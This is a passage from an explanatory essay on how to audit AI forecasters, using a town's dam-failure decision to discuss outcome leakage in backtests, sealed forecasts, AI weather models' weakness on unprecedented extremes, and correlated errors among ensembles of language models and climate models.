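Here *w* is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model memorised the outcome. Leakage multiplies the error by 1 − *w*, and therefore the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². This reduces the leak-free score by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)², which equals *w*(2 − *w*).

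Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have forecast 30%, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.7², or 0.49. If partial memorisation moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the score falls to 0.35², or 0.1225. The score has fallen by 0.3675, which is three quarters of the reduction that full memorisation would produce. If the forecast moves only 30% of the way (*w* = 0.3), the share is still 51%.

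Leakage improves a forecast most when the outcome was a surprise, which makes it a serious problem in testing forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose that, without leakage, the system would give each of 1,000 dams a 1% chance of failure, and ten of them fail. With *w* at only 0.02, the forecasts for those ten rise to about 3%, above the 2% threshold, while the rest stay just below 1%. In the backtest, the system would appear to catch every failure without a false alarm. Its average Brier score would improve by only about 0.0004, which would be easy to miss.

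Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately introducing leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted most of the results within the margin of error, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read. Leakage might therefore have to be stronger than in the dam example to do the same damage.

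### Two ways to measure leakage

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, which a known training cutoff can provide. Without leakage, a model's error should change gradually as questions get later. Because the model can't have learned outcomes from after the cutoff in training, a sudden rise in error at that date is a sign of leakage, provided nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly there.

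The method found the planted leakage at the right date, but it measured a jump of 0.052 when the true average gain was only 0.024. Part of the excess arose because most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse.

Testers can instead compare the audited model with a clean control, a model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. They measure how much each model's performance falls from earlier to later questions and count any extra fall in the audited model as leakage. This assumes that both would have declined equally without leakage. Qwen3.5's performance fell by 0.060 and that of its control, GPT-5, by 0.040, so the leakage estimate was 0.020, which was within the margin of error. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate rose to 0.055, because a weak model does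 not show the normal decline. Retraining the audited model on old text would not provide a good control either, because the retrained model would be too outdated to stand in for the current one.

The two methods mostly found no significant leakage in recent commercial models. Four models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other companies, and none of five showed significant leakage against the clean control. A more sensitive test did find a jump when it compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, but the largest jump that Zhang and Stadie found at dates with no cutoff was 0.048.

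The other models may still have leakage despite their negative results. Depending on the model, the tests could reliably detect leakage only if it changed the Brier score by at least about 0.05 to 0.11. Moving the dam forecast from 4% to 1% barely changes that score, so leakage far too small to detect could still reverse the town's decision.

If a ten-year question settles a month after the cutoff, the model may already know that the dam stood for nearly all of the ten years. Error would then rise very little at the cutoff, even if the model had relied heavily on knowledge from after the forecast date.

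### Sealing forecasts in advance

Zhang and Stadie recommend testing the forecaster on events that have not yet happened whenever the user can wait, because no outcome exists to leak. The user must still be sure that the vendor did not alter the forecasts afterwards. To provide this assurance, the vendor can put its forecasts in a file and publish the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent timestamp shows when the fingerprint existed. Once the outcomes are known, the vendor releases the file and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

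The file should include a long random string. Without one, an outsider could compute the fingerprint for every percentage from 0 to 100 and, if the file held only one forecast, identify it before it was unsealed.

The protocol in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) also fixes in advance the list of candidates, the rule for judging success, and the comparison with chance. It is for predicting which medical research topics will grow, but it would work equally well for forecasts about dams. Gracia's development work shows why the rules must be set first. Choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes out of 120, while the same procedure run without seeing the scores gave 82.

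A vendor could also cheat by sealing a 1% forecast and a 4% forecast for the same dam and later revealing only the better one. Gracia's protocol keeps withdrawn lists on record, with each withdrawal declared. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest that records every sealed entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Anyone can register, though, so a company could still enter several forecasters and advertise only the one that scored best.

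*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scored systems on ForecastBench questions but left out forecasts completed after the submission deadline, because the systems could have searched for the outcomes.

Sealing a forecast proves when it existed, but its accuracy can't be judged until the outcome is known. Gracia cannot judge the sealed lists until 2029 and 2030. Even when questions settle quickly, a test needs many of them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 questions to detect a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and about four times as many to detect an improvement of 0.01.

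If the town must decide next month, forecasts sealed today can't be tested well in time. Suppose the vendor seals a 4% ten-year forecast of failure for each of 1,000 dams. If the forecasts are right and the risk is constant, there is a 71% chance that none of the dams fails in the first month. If the true ten-year chance is 1%, there is a 92% chance. A month without failures would therefore be only 1.3 times as likely if the lower figure were right.

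## Forecasts for conditions that have not occurred before

An auditor who trusts a new forecast because the system was accurate in the past is assuming that the new case is like the past ones. A long record free of leakage is evidence of past accuracy, but that assumption needs separate evidence, which is hard to find when a disaster would involve conditions that nobody has recorded.

Suppose the system gives the dam a 1% chance of failing in the next ten years, and its forecasts have proved right for dams that met ordinary weather. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a storm in those ten years heavier than any in the region's records. If the dam would have a 31% chance of failing in a decade with such a storm, its overall chance of failing is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31%, or 4%. Even an 11% chance in such a decade would bring the total to the 2% threshold. The town cannot tell from a track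 record in decades without such a storm whether the right figure is 1%, 11% or 31%.

### Thousands of forecasts, few extremes

Weather models are the easiest AI forecasters to check because they make new forecasts every day and the outcomes are known within about two weeks. Even so, few of those outcomes are extreme events. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports one Atlantic hurricane in all of 2026, against an average of seven.

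After each season, the US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts and those of the models it consults. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 240 official Atlantic forecasts from 2025. A Google DeepMind model predicted the storms' tracks slightly better than the centre's forecasters up to three days ahead and roughly matched them on intensity, the maximum wind speed. But intensity was unusually hard to forecast in the Atlantic that year. Three of the five Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, and the forecasters' intensity errors at two and a half to five days were 40–50% above their five-year average. In the eastern Pacific, the centre's intensity errors at two to five days were 20–30% below average, so results from one ocean alone would have given a buyer a poor idea of results in the other.

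The centre published those figures at the end of March 2026, so official scores for 2026 are probably some months away. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary scores compiled by a former branch chief at the centre. In these, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts in both oceans. Three days ahead, it predicted the landfall time of Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane, to within a few hours. The leading physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late.

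A model that predicts hurricane tracks well may not predict anything else well. In 2025 an AI model from the European centre, ECMWF, beat the centre's physics-based model on tracks but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Cangialosi and colleagues report that the physics-based model had little or no skill on intensity either. In Wendy Parker's terms, the AI model might be adequate for the purpose of choosing which stretch of coast to evacuate but useless for judging whether a roof will hold. For the dam, the town needs to know about rainfall, which the track and intensity scores don't measure.

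Good average accuracy can hide poor performance in rare cases, even for cyclone tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the best AI ensemble gave the storm's true positions a higher probability than ECMWF's did, but it underestimated peak winds. The comparison left out occasions when no cyclone formed, so it cannot show whether storms form as often as the AI ensemble predicts. A town would need to know that to decide whether to act at all.

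Average scores can become less informative when developers train models to optimise them. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where more than 200 experts discussed this problem. Meteorologists used to compute scores after the forecast, but many developers now use the same scores in training, which changes how the models forecast. If a model predicts a sharp peak of rain slightly in the wrong place, some scores penalise it twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where none fell. A smooth forecast with no peak scores better but is of little use to anyone worried about floods. After the workshop, researchers planned separate tests of extremes and of physical consistency, and agreed to keep training data apart from test data.

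### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Meteorologists call an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the records a gray swan. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by leaving strong storms out of a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather records for 1979–2015 but excluded every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this cutoff removed roughly Categories 3 to 5.

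Removing the strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter, and the smaller dataset alone might have harmed the model. As a control, the researchers trained another version on a dataset of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones and omitted other samples at random. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

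The results for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then stay above 980 hPa for five days. When the researchers started that version with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in that data.

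The usual checks would have missed this failure. All three versions scored about the same on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strong ones, and nothing in the failed forecasts marked them as unreliable. Checking physical plausibility would not have helped either. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure approximately balance each other above the lowest layer of air. Both the full version and the deprived one broke that balance near the storm's centre, and the full version followed it no more closely, although it forecast the storms far better.

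The researchers chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because training it took little compute. They expected newer models to share the weakness but did not test them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on real weather that broke the 1979–2017 record for its place and calendar month. In 2020 there were about 249,000 such records for heat, cold and wind, although one heatwave can count at hundreds of neighbouring points. The AI models were mostly more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on ordinary weather but less accurate on the records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

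Testing only on days when a record was broken would favour a model that forecasts records all the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the cases where each model had forecast a record, and the physics-based model still performed best.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind disagree that machine learning is poor at extremes. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, they tested their cyclone model on storms from 2023 to 2025. For 2023–2024, its average track error at five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it also beat a specialised American model on intensity. These results make it a better hurricane forecaster than anything Zhang and colleagues tested. But the model was trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and before each test year the researchers retrained it on all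 data up to the end of the previous year. It had plenty of severe storms to learn from, so these results don't show how well it would forecast a storm stronger than all of them.

### New to one place, familiar elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean, and these did much better. The version trained without strong storms from the western Pacific forecast that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and for three of the 13 it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong storms in the Atlantic and other oceans.

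The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. But temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and the model could not apply what it had learned from the storms outside the tropics to strong tropical cyclones.

The same distinction may explain AI models' successful forecasts of extreme rain in Dubai. In April 2024, a storm brought the city 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three AI models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while the third stayed below 33 mm. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other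 parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers think the successful models learned from those storms, a process they call translocation, and they found no sign that the models extrapolated from weaker ones. Their evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because retraining these larger models from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much.

A storm larger than any recorded in the town's valley may be ordinary elsewhere. The town should ask whether the system's track record includes dams of the same construction, in any country, that faced that much water. A track record on concrete dams that survived great floods would be weak evidence about an earth dam, which water can wear away once it flows over the top.

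### Projecting a climate that nobody has measured

Climate projections concern greenhouse gas concentrations for which there are no thermometer records, and projections for 2100 cannot yet be checked against observations. Modellers therefore rely on physics, including conservation of energy, which holds at any concentration. A climate model calculates how much heat the gases trap, how air and oceans move it, and how much escapes to space.

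Climate models are only partly derived from physics, however. Clouds are smaller than most models' grid cells, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjust some of the numbers to match observations. Numbers that suit today's climate may be wrong for a warmer one. Adjustment also weakens tests on the past, because a model tuned to match the twentieth century should reproduce it.

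Old projections provide a better test, since nobody could tune them to temperatures that had not happened yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with global temperatures up to 2017 at the latest. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

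A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because emissions turned out differently from what the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7, so they calculated for each projection, and for the real world:

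implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × temperature change ÷ forcing change

Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 watts per square meter and projected 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection would be 50% too high. But the projection and the observations both imply 2.2°C of warming from a doubling of CO2, so the model's response to forcing would be right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

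The calculation also showed that some projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too readily because they ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, and their forcing was too low because they ignored every influence except carbon dioxide. These errors partly cancelled out. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperatures but failed the second test.

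Over the period, carbon dioxide rose from about 325 parts per million to just over 400, far above any level the early modellers had measured. Most of these models therefore extrapolated successfully, and the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models probably get things right "for mostly the right reasons". That conclusion seems fair for global average temperature, the only quantity in the study, but the results are weaker support for a projection of rainfall in one valley. The 17 projections also provide fewer than 17 independent tests, because three came from a single 1988 paper.

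The town could use the same method by having the vendor list the assumptions behind its 4% forecast, such as continued maintenance. If the owner then stops repairing the dam and it fails, an auditor can distinguish the mistaken assumption from poor judgment about dams.

### Leaving model-land

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean a world where a model's assumptions are all true and its probabilities are therefore correct. Decision-makers who treat a model's results as facts about the real world confuse it with model-land. Thompson and Smith describe two ways to avoid this mistake. If a model repeatedly forecasts the same kind of thing, as weather models do, people can compare its forecasts with what happens. If it forecasts something without precedent, experts have to judge how likely it is to mislead and report that judgment along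 with the result.

Testing an AI forecaster on simulated events does not verify its forecasts for unprecedented conditions. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) made small changes to the conditions from which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022, until a weather model turned the storm towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for emergency planning, such as checking whether a town's dam would survive one. But if an AI forecaster predicts the simulated storm correctly, that shows only that it agrees with the model that produced the storm, and both could be wrong about the atmosphere.

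### A 5% forecast about AI

Forecasts of AI progress can't draw on a long series of similar cases or on established physics. For example, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, shortly before it solved one.

One way to forecast such an event is from past frequency. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by summer 2026, when the forecasters answered. That rate is about 4% a year, or 2% for the remaining half-year. The forecasters' 5% was higher, so they may have made some allowance for AI. But the rate describes human mathematicians, and nobody had a comparable record for the AI systems in the question.

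The miss alone is modest evidence against the forecasters. If 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Suppose an auditor considers two possibilities: the forecasters are well calibrated on AI, or events they put at 5% really happen 30% of the time. The auditor starts with odds of ten to one in favor of good calibration. A miss is six times as likely under the second possibility, so one miss lowers the odds to ten to six, which still favors good calibration. A second independent miss would make poor calibration more likely, while each 5% event that failed to happen would raise the odds of good calibration slightly.

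Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, but reports that some experts see no problem. A list of failed forecasts cannot settle the dispute, since it leaves out the successes. The failures are also not independent. If AI research speeds up unexpectedly, dozens of forecasts made in the same year will all be too low, which is closer to one failure than to dozens.

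Repeated errors in one direction are better evidence of bias than a single error. If forecasters were equally likely to be too high or too low each year, the chance of five underestimates in a row would be about 3%. Alexander's report that they have underestimated progress every year therefore deserves weight, and it gives a buyer good reason to be suspicious of a forecast that an AI breakthrough is unlikely. To test the claim properly, someone would have to choose the questions in advance, collect sealed forecasts and count every outcome, including breakthroughs that forecasters expected but that didn't happen.

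### Every forecast extrapolates

A vendor could fairly reply that every forecast goes beyond past cases, since no two dams are identical and no two days have exactly the same weather. An auditor who rejected every forecast about new conditions would also have to reject the engineers' estimates and the town's assumption that a dam that stood last year will stand this year.

Some extrapolations have much better support than others, for example because the mechanism is understood. An engineer can calculate how much water a dam's spillway (the channel that releases excess water) can carry, and what inflow would make the reservoir overflow. The calculation holds even for a flood that nobody has seen, provided the spillway is clear and the gates open. If the AI forecaster gives a low chance of failure in a flood that the spillway cannot carry, the town should ask why.

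The vendor can also test extrapolation directly, as Sun and colleagues did, by training the system without the most severe cases and then having it forecast them. Training one copy of FourCastNet took about seven days on four processors, so their 25 copies needed about 700 processor-days. This method is practical for a small model of dam failures, but retraining a large language model would take far more computation, and instructing it to ignore its training data does not work reliably.

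An easier test uses the cases already in the record. The auditor can sort them by severity and check whether the forecast errors grow towards the extreme end, as they did for the AI weather models. If dams hit by the heaviest floods on record failed more often than the system predicted, its predicted failure rate for an even heavier flood is probably too low.

All of this requires someone to notice that the case is new, and the system may not warn them. Checking one feature at a time can miss a new combination of familiar features. Before the Dubai storm, the region had seen winds as strong and air as humid, but never together in a way that carried so much moisture north. Similarly, a vendor's record may include many old earth dams and many violent storms, but no case of a violent storm hitting an old earth dam.

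## When agreement between models counts as evidence

If nobody can test an AI forecaster on storms like the one the town fears, the town can ask for more opinions. Suppose it buys forecasts from three companies, and all three put the dam's chance of failing at 4%. The agreement seems to support the figure, by an argument with two premises:

1. The three forecasters agree on 4%.
2. They would be unlikely to agree on 4% if it were wrong.

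So 4% is probably right.

It is easy to check that the forecasters agree, but hard to know how likely they would be to agree on a wrong figure. Suppose the true chance is either 4% or 1%, and each forecaster has an 80% chance of forecasting 4% if that is correct and a 20% chance of forecasting 4% if the truth is 1%. One forecast of 4% then favours the higher figure by four to one. If the three forecasters make mistakes independently, their agreement on 4% favours it by 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to one. If all three companies resell the same system, the evidence stays at four to one.

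### Two ways to justify the argument

Wendy Parker examined this argument in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). One way to justify it is to show that at least one model in the group is probably right about the prediction. If all the models then agree, the prediction is probably true. This works if the group includes a model for every way the climate might plausibly behave. The other way is to show, as in the 64-to-one calculation, that the models would be much more likely to agree if the prediction were true than if it were false. That requires their errors to be largely independent.

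Parker concluded that the climate models of the time met neither requirement. Their agreement on a prediction about future climate change did not show that the prediction was likely to be true, or even that scientists should be much more confident in it. This does not mean that the prediction is false or that the models are useless. The philosopher Dethier thinks the problem lies in using agreement as evidence, not in the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative.

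The dam forecasts could fail both requirements. If none of the three systems had access to the seepage measurements in the operator's files, the group does not span the uncertainty about the dam. If all three used the same alarming news story, their errors are not independent.

### Ten models that count for 1.6

A short calculation shows how much shared error costs. Let *n* forecasters each have an error that averages zero and has variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of their average combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

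variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Ten models with a correlation *r* of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. A hundred count as 1.66, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here.

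Real ensembles (sets of models, or of runs of one model, whose forecasts people compare or combine) can lose this much. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that in the COVID-19 forecast ensemble run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the median model's error was 13% below that of a simple baseline, and the ensemble's was 34% below. Typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent forecasters, so the ensemble improved on the median model about as much as 1.7 independent models would have.

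The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so it understates the error when forecasters share a bias. If every forecaster overstates the danger to dams by two percentage points, the average does too, whatever the correlation between their errors.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists faced the problem of shared errors between models long before AI forecasters existed. Their largest ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), to which research centres submit whatever models they have. CMIP was not designed to sample all plausible climate models, so the spread of its results does not measure the uncertainty. If every model omits the same process, the spread will be too narrow.

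Modelling centres also borrow one another's code, use the same approximate formulas for clouds and tune their models to the same observations. A centre that submits three versions of one model is counted three times in a simple average.

One remedy gives each model a weight proportional to

exp(−*D*²/*a*²) / [1 + Σ exp(−*S*²/*b*²)]

Here *D* is the distance between the model's simulation of the past and the observations, and *S* is the distance between its output and another model's. The sum runs over all the other models. The constants *a* and *b* set how strongly the scheme penalises inaccuracy and duplication, respectively. If a model has an exact copy in the ensemble, *S* is zero for that pair, and each gets about half the weight it would have had without the other. However, the scheme penalises similarity whatever its cause, so two models that independently got the atmosphere right lose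 weight just as two that share code do.

### The hot models

Weighting became urgent with CMIP6, the latest generation of models. According to Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, about 20% of them projected warming of 5°C or more from a doubling of carbon dioxide. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* explains that these models had more sophisticated treatments of ice, water and clouds, which appear to have pushed some of the results up. Two of the hot models, Britain's HadGEM3 and UKESM1, use the same model of the atmosphere, so a simple average would have counted one treatment of clouds twice.

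The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had to decide how to treat the hot models in its 2021 report. The usual practice, "model democracy", treats every model as equal. This time the IPCC compared the models' warming with evidence from ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of physical processes (Lange 2022, *Too Hot To Be True*). It judged that the hot models probably overestimated warming. It concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide would most likely cause between 2.5 and 4°C of warming, and it published an assessed range for future temperatures instead of the models' raw spread. Reason's *Climate Change* reports that this lowered the projections by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario.

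The assessed range covered only global temperature. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that this was a problem for researchers who study local rainfall or daily extremes, because they still needed the output of individual models. Climate Foresight describes a study that projected 18°C of warming by 2300 under high emissions and a mass extinction of ocean species, an outcome scientists consider extremely unlikely.

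In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and others urged the rest of the field to follow the IPCC and weight the models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues disagreed in a letter to the journal, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Giving hot models equal weight overstates expected warming, but a planner who excludes them may overlook a disaster that the evidence suggests is unlikely but possible. Giving them a low weight instead of none avoids both mistakes.

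The IPCC's evidence was stronger than more agreement among models would have been, because it came from different methods. For example, a mistake in a model's cloud formulas cannot affect a thermometer reading.

### How often language models err together

Language models also have a lot in common, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. People would probably exceed 33% too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for a town that wants the three best systems.

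In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested markets in which ten language-model agents traded. If each agent were wrong 44% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all ten would be wrong on about one question in 3,700. Instead, the results clustered at the extremes, with all ten right or all ten wrong.

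Those were mostly questions with known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such models count as about 1.2 independent models (Spiro gives 1.3).

That figure exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model's forecast is compared with the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and two forecasters estimate it with independent mistakes of about ten points. If the event happens, both look about 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both look about 30 points too high. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.95, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

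Spiro also found that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. If that tendency extended to dams, three forecasts of 4% could agree because all three were too high. These models are old, though, and they answered without searching for news.

Search does not remove shared errors either. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how market questions had turned out. The outcomes were already settled, so chance did not affect the models' errors, yet the correlations between those errors were still 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by one percentage point, while independent errors would have allowed a gain of about nine points. The models often failed together because the pages they retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

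### Why ten bots beat 274

Enlarging an ensemble without regard to quality can make its forecasts worse, as happened in Metaculus's FutureEval tournament. In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, almost matching the professional forecasters, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the small teams were too small to distinguish from noise.

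The effect of adding a weaker forecaster can be worked out for a team of two. Let the weaker one's typical error be *k* times the stronger one's. If the stronger one's error has variance 1, their average has variance (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*)/4, so averaging beats using the stronger one alone only if

*k*² + 2*rk* < 3

If two forecasters' errors are independent, a simple average of their forecasts is more accurate than the better forecaster alone as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than 73% larger. The limit falls to 23% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 5% when the correlation is 0.9. A bot that is clearly worse than the leaders and runs on the same language model will therefore usually make a simple average worse. FutureEval has many similar bots. About a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own, and these all used the same prompt.

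Unusual errors do not make up for poor forecasts. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the model whose errors were least correlated with the market's was Intellect-3 (0.19), but it did poorly on questions where the market's forecast was near 50%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best ensembles combined models that were both accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other leading models.

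Combining models' forecasts with weights learned from settled questions can work better than taking a simple average. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that had settled after every model's training cutoff. The weighted forecast beat every individual model and all the simple averages. The town cannot copy this method directly because it has no comparable set of settled dam forecasts to learn the weights from.

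### Runs, prompts, models and methods

An institution that asks for several AI forecasts may receive several runs of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Errors of repeated runs of one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs provided only as much information as 1.10 independent runs.

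On each question, the runs varied independently around the model's average answer, but that average was usually wrong. Averaging ten runs, as the AIA Forecaster does, should reduce this variation but not the model's own error, although separate news searches may make its runs differ more than these did.

Changing the prompt helped a little at best. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent a different way to break a problem down, the team's error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. Making the models' answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most.

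Errors were less correlated between different models than between runs of one model. The correlation between different models was still 0.591, so 30 of them would count as only 1.65 independent models. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used just one of those models. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Models with different brand names are also not necessarily independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that differences in how two models were made help predict whether they fail together.

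Forecasts made by different methods are the most likely to have independent errors. For the dam, the town could compare a language model's forecast with an engineer's calculation of what the spillway can carry and with the failure rate of similar dams. Even then, the methods may share inputs. AI weather models, for example, are trained on historical records that a physics-based model helped to fill in, so they can reproduce some of its errors.

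### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement shows that at least some of the forecasts are wrong, and it sets a minimum for how wrong they are. If *t* is the true chance and *p̄* is the average of the forecasts *pᵢ*, then

average of (*pᵢ* − *t*)² = (*p̄* − *t*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

The last term is the spread of the forecasts, which the town can calculate without knowing *t*. If the three companies had said 1%, 4% and 10%, their average would be 5% and the spread term would be 14. Whatever *t* is, the root-mean-square error of the forecasts would be at least 3.7 percentage points (the square root of 14).

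When all three forecasts are 4%, the spread term is zero and the equation puts no upper limit on the error. For example, the weather models trained on data without strong cyclones all predicted that Hurricane Lee would stay far weaker than it became.

If the forecasts differ widely, the town should find out why before averaging them. The company that said 10% may have misread the question, or it may be the only one that found the latest inspection report. Douven's results suggest that such differences are informative. When Douven searched for simple formulas that imitated a neural network trained to combine the 15 models, the simplest useful one relied entirely on disagreement between models.

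The town needs the forecasts each system made before seeing the others' answers, because discussion can remove disagreement without removing the error. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate among copies of a model cut the spread of their answers by 93%, while the error they shared hardly changed. Xu and colleagues, however, report that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models. They also describe preventing herding by giving each agent different evidence to read.

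### Three forecasts of 4%

The value of the three matching forecasts to the town depends on how their mistakes could arise and on what the town believed beforehand. Suppose the safety ratings of similar dams made a 1% chance of failure ten times as probable as a 4% chance. Before consulting the companies, the town would then have estimated the chance of failure at about 1.3%, which is below the 2% threshold for draining the reservoir.

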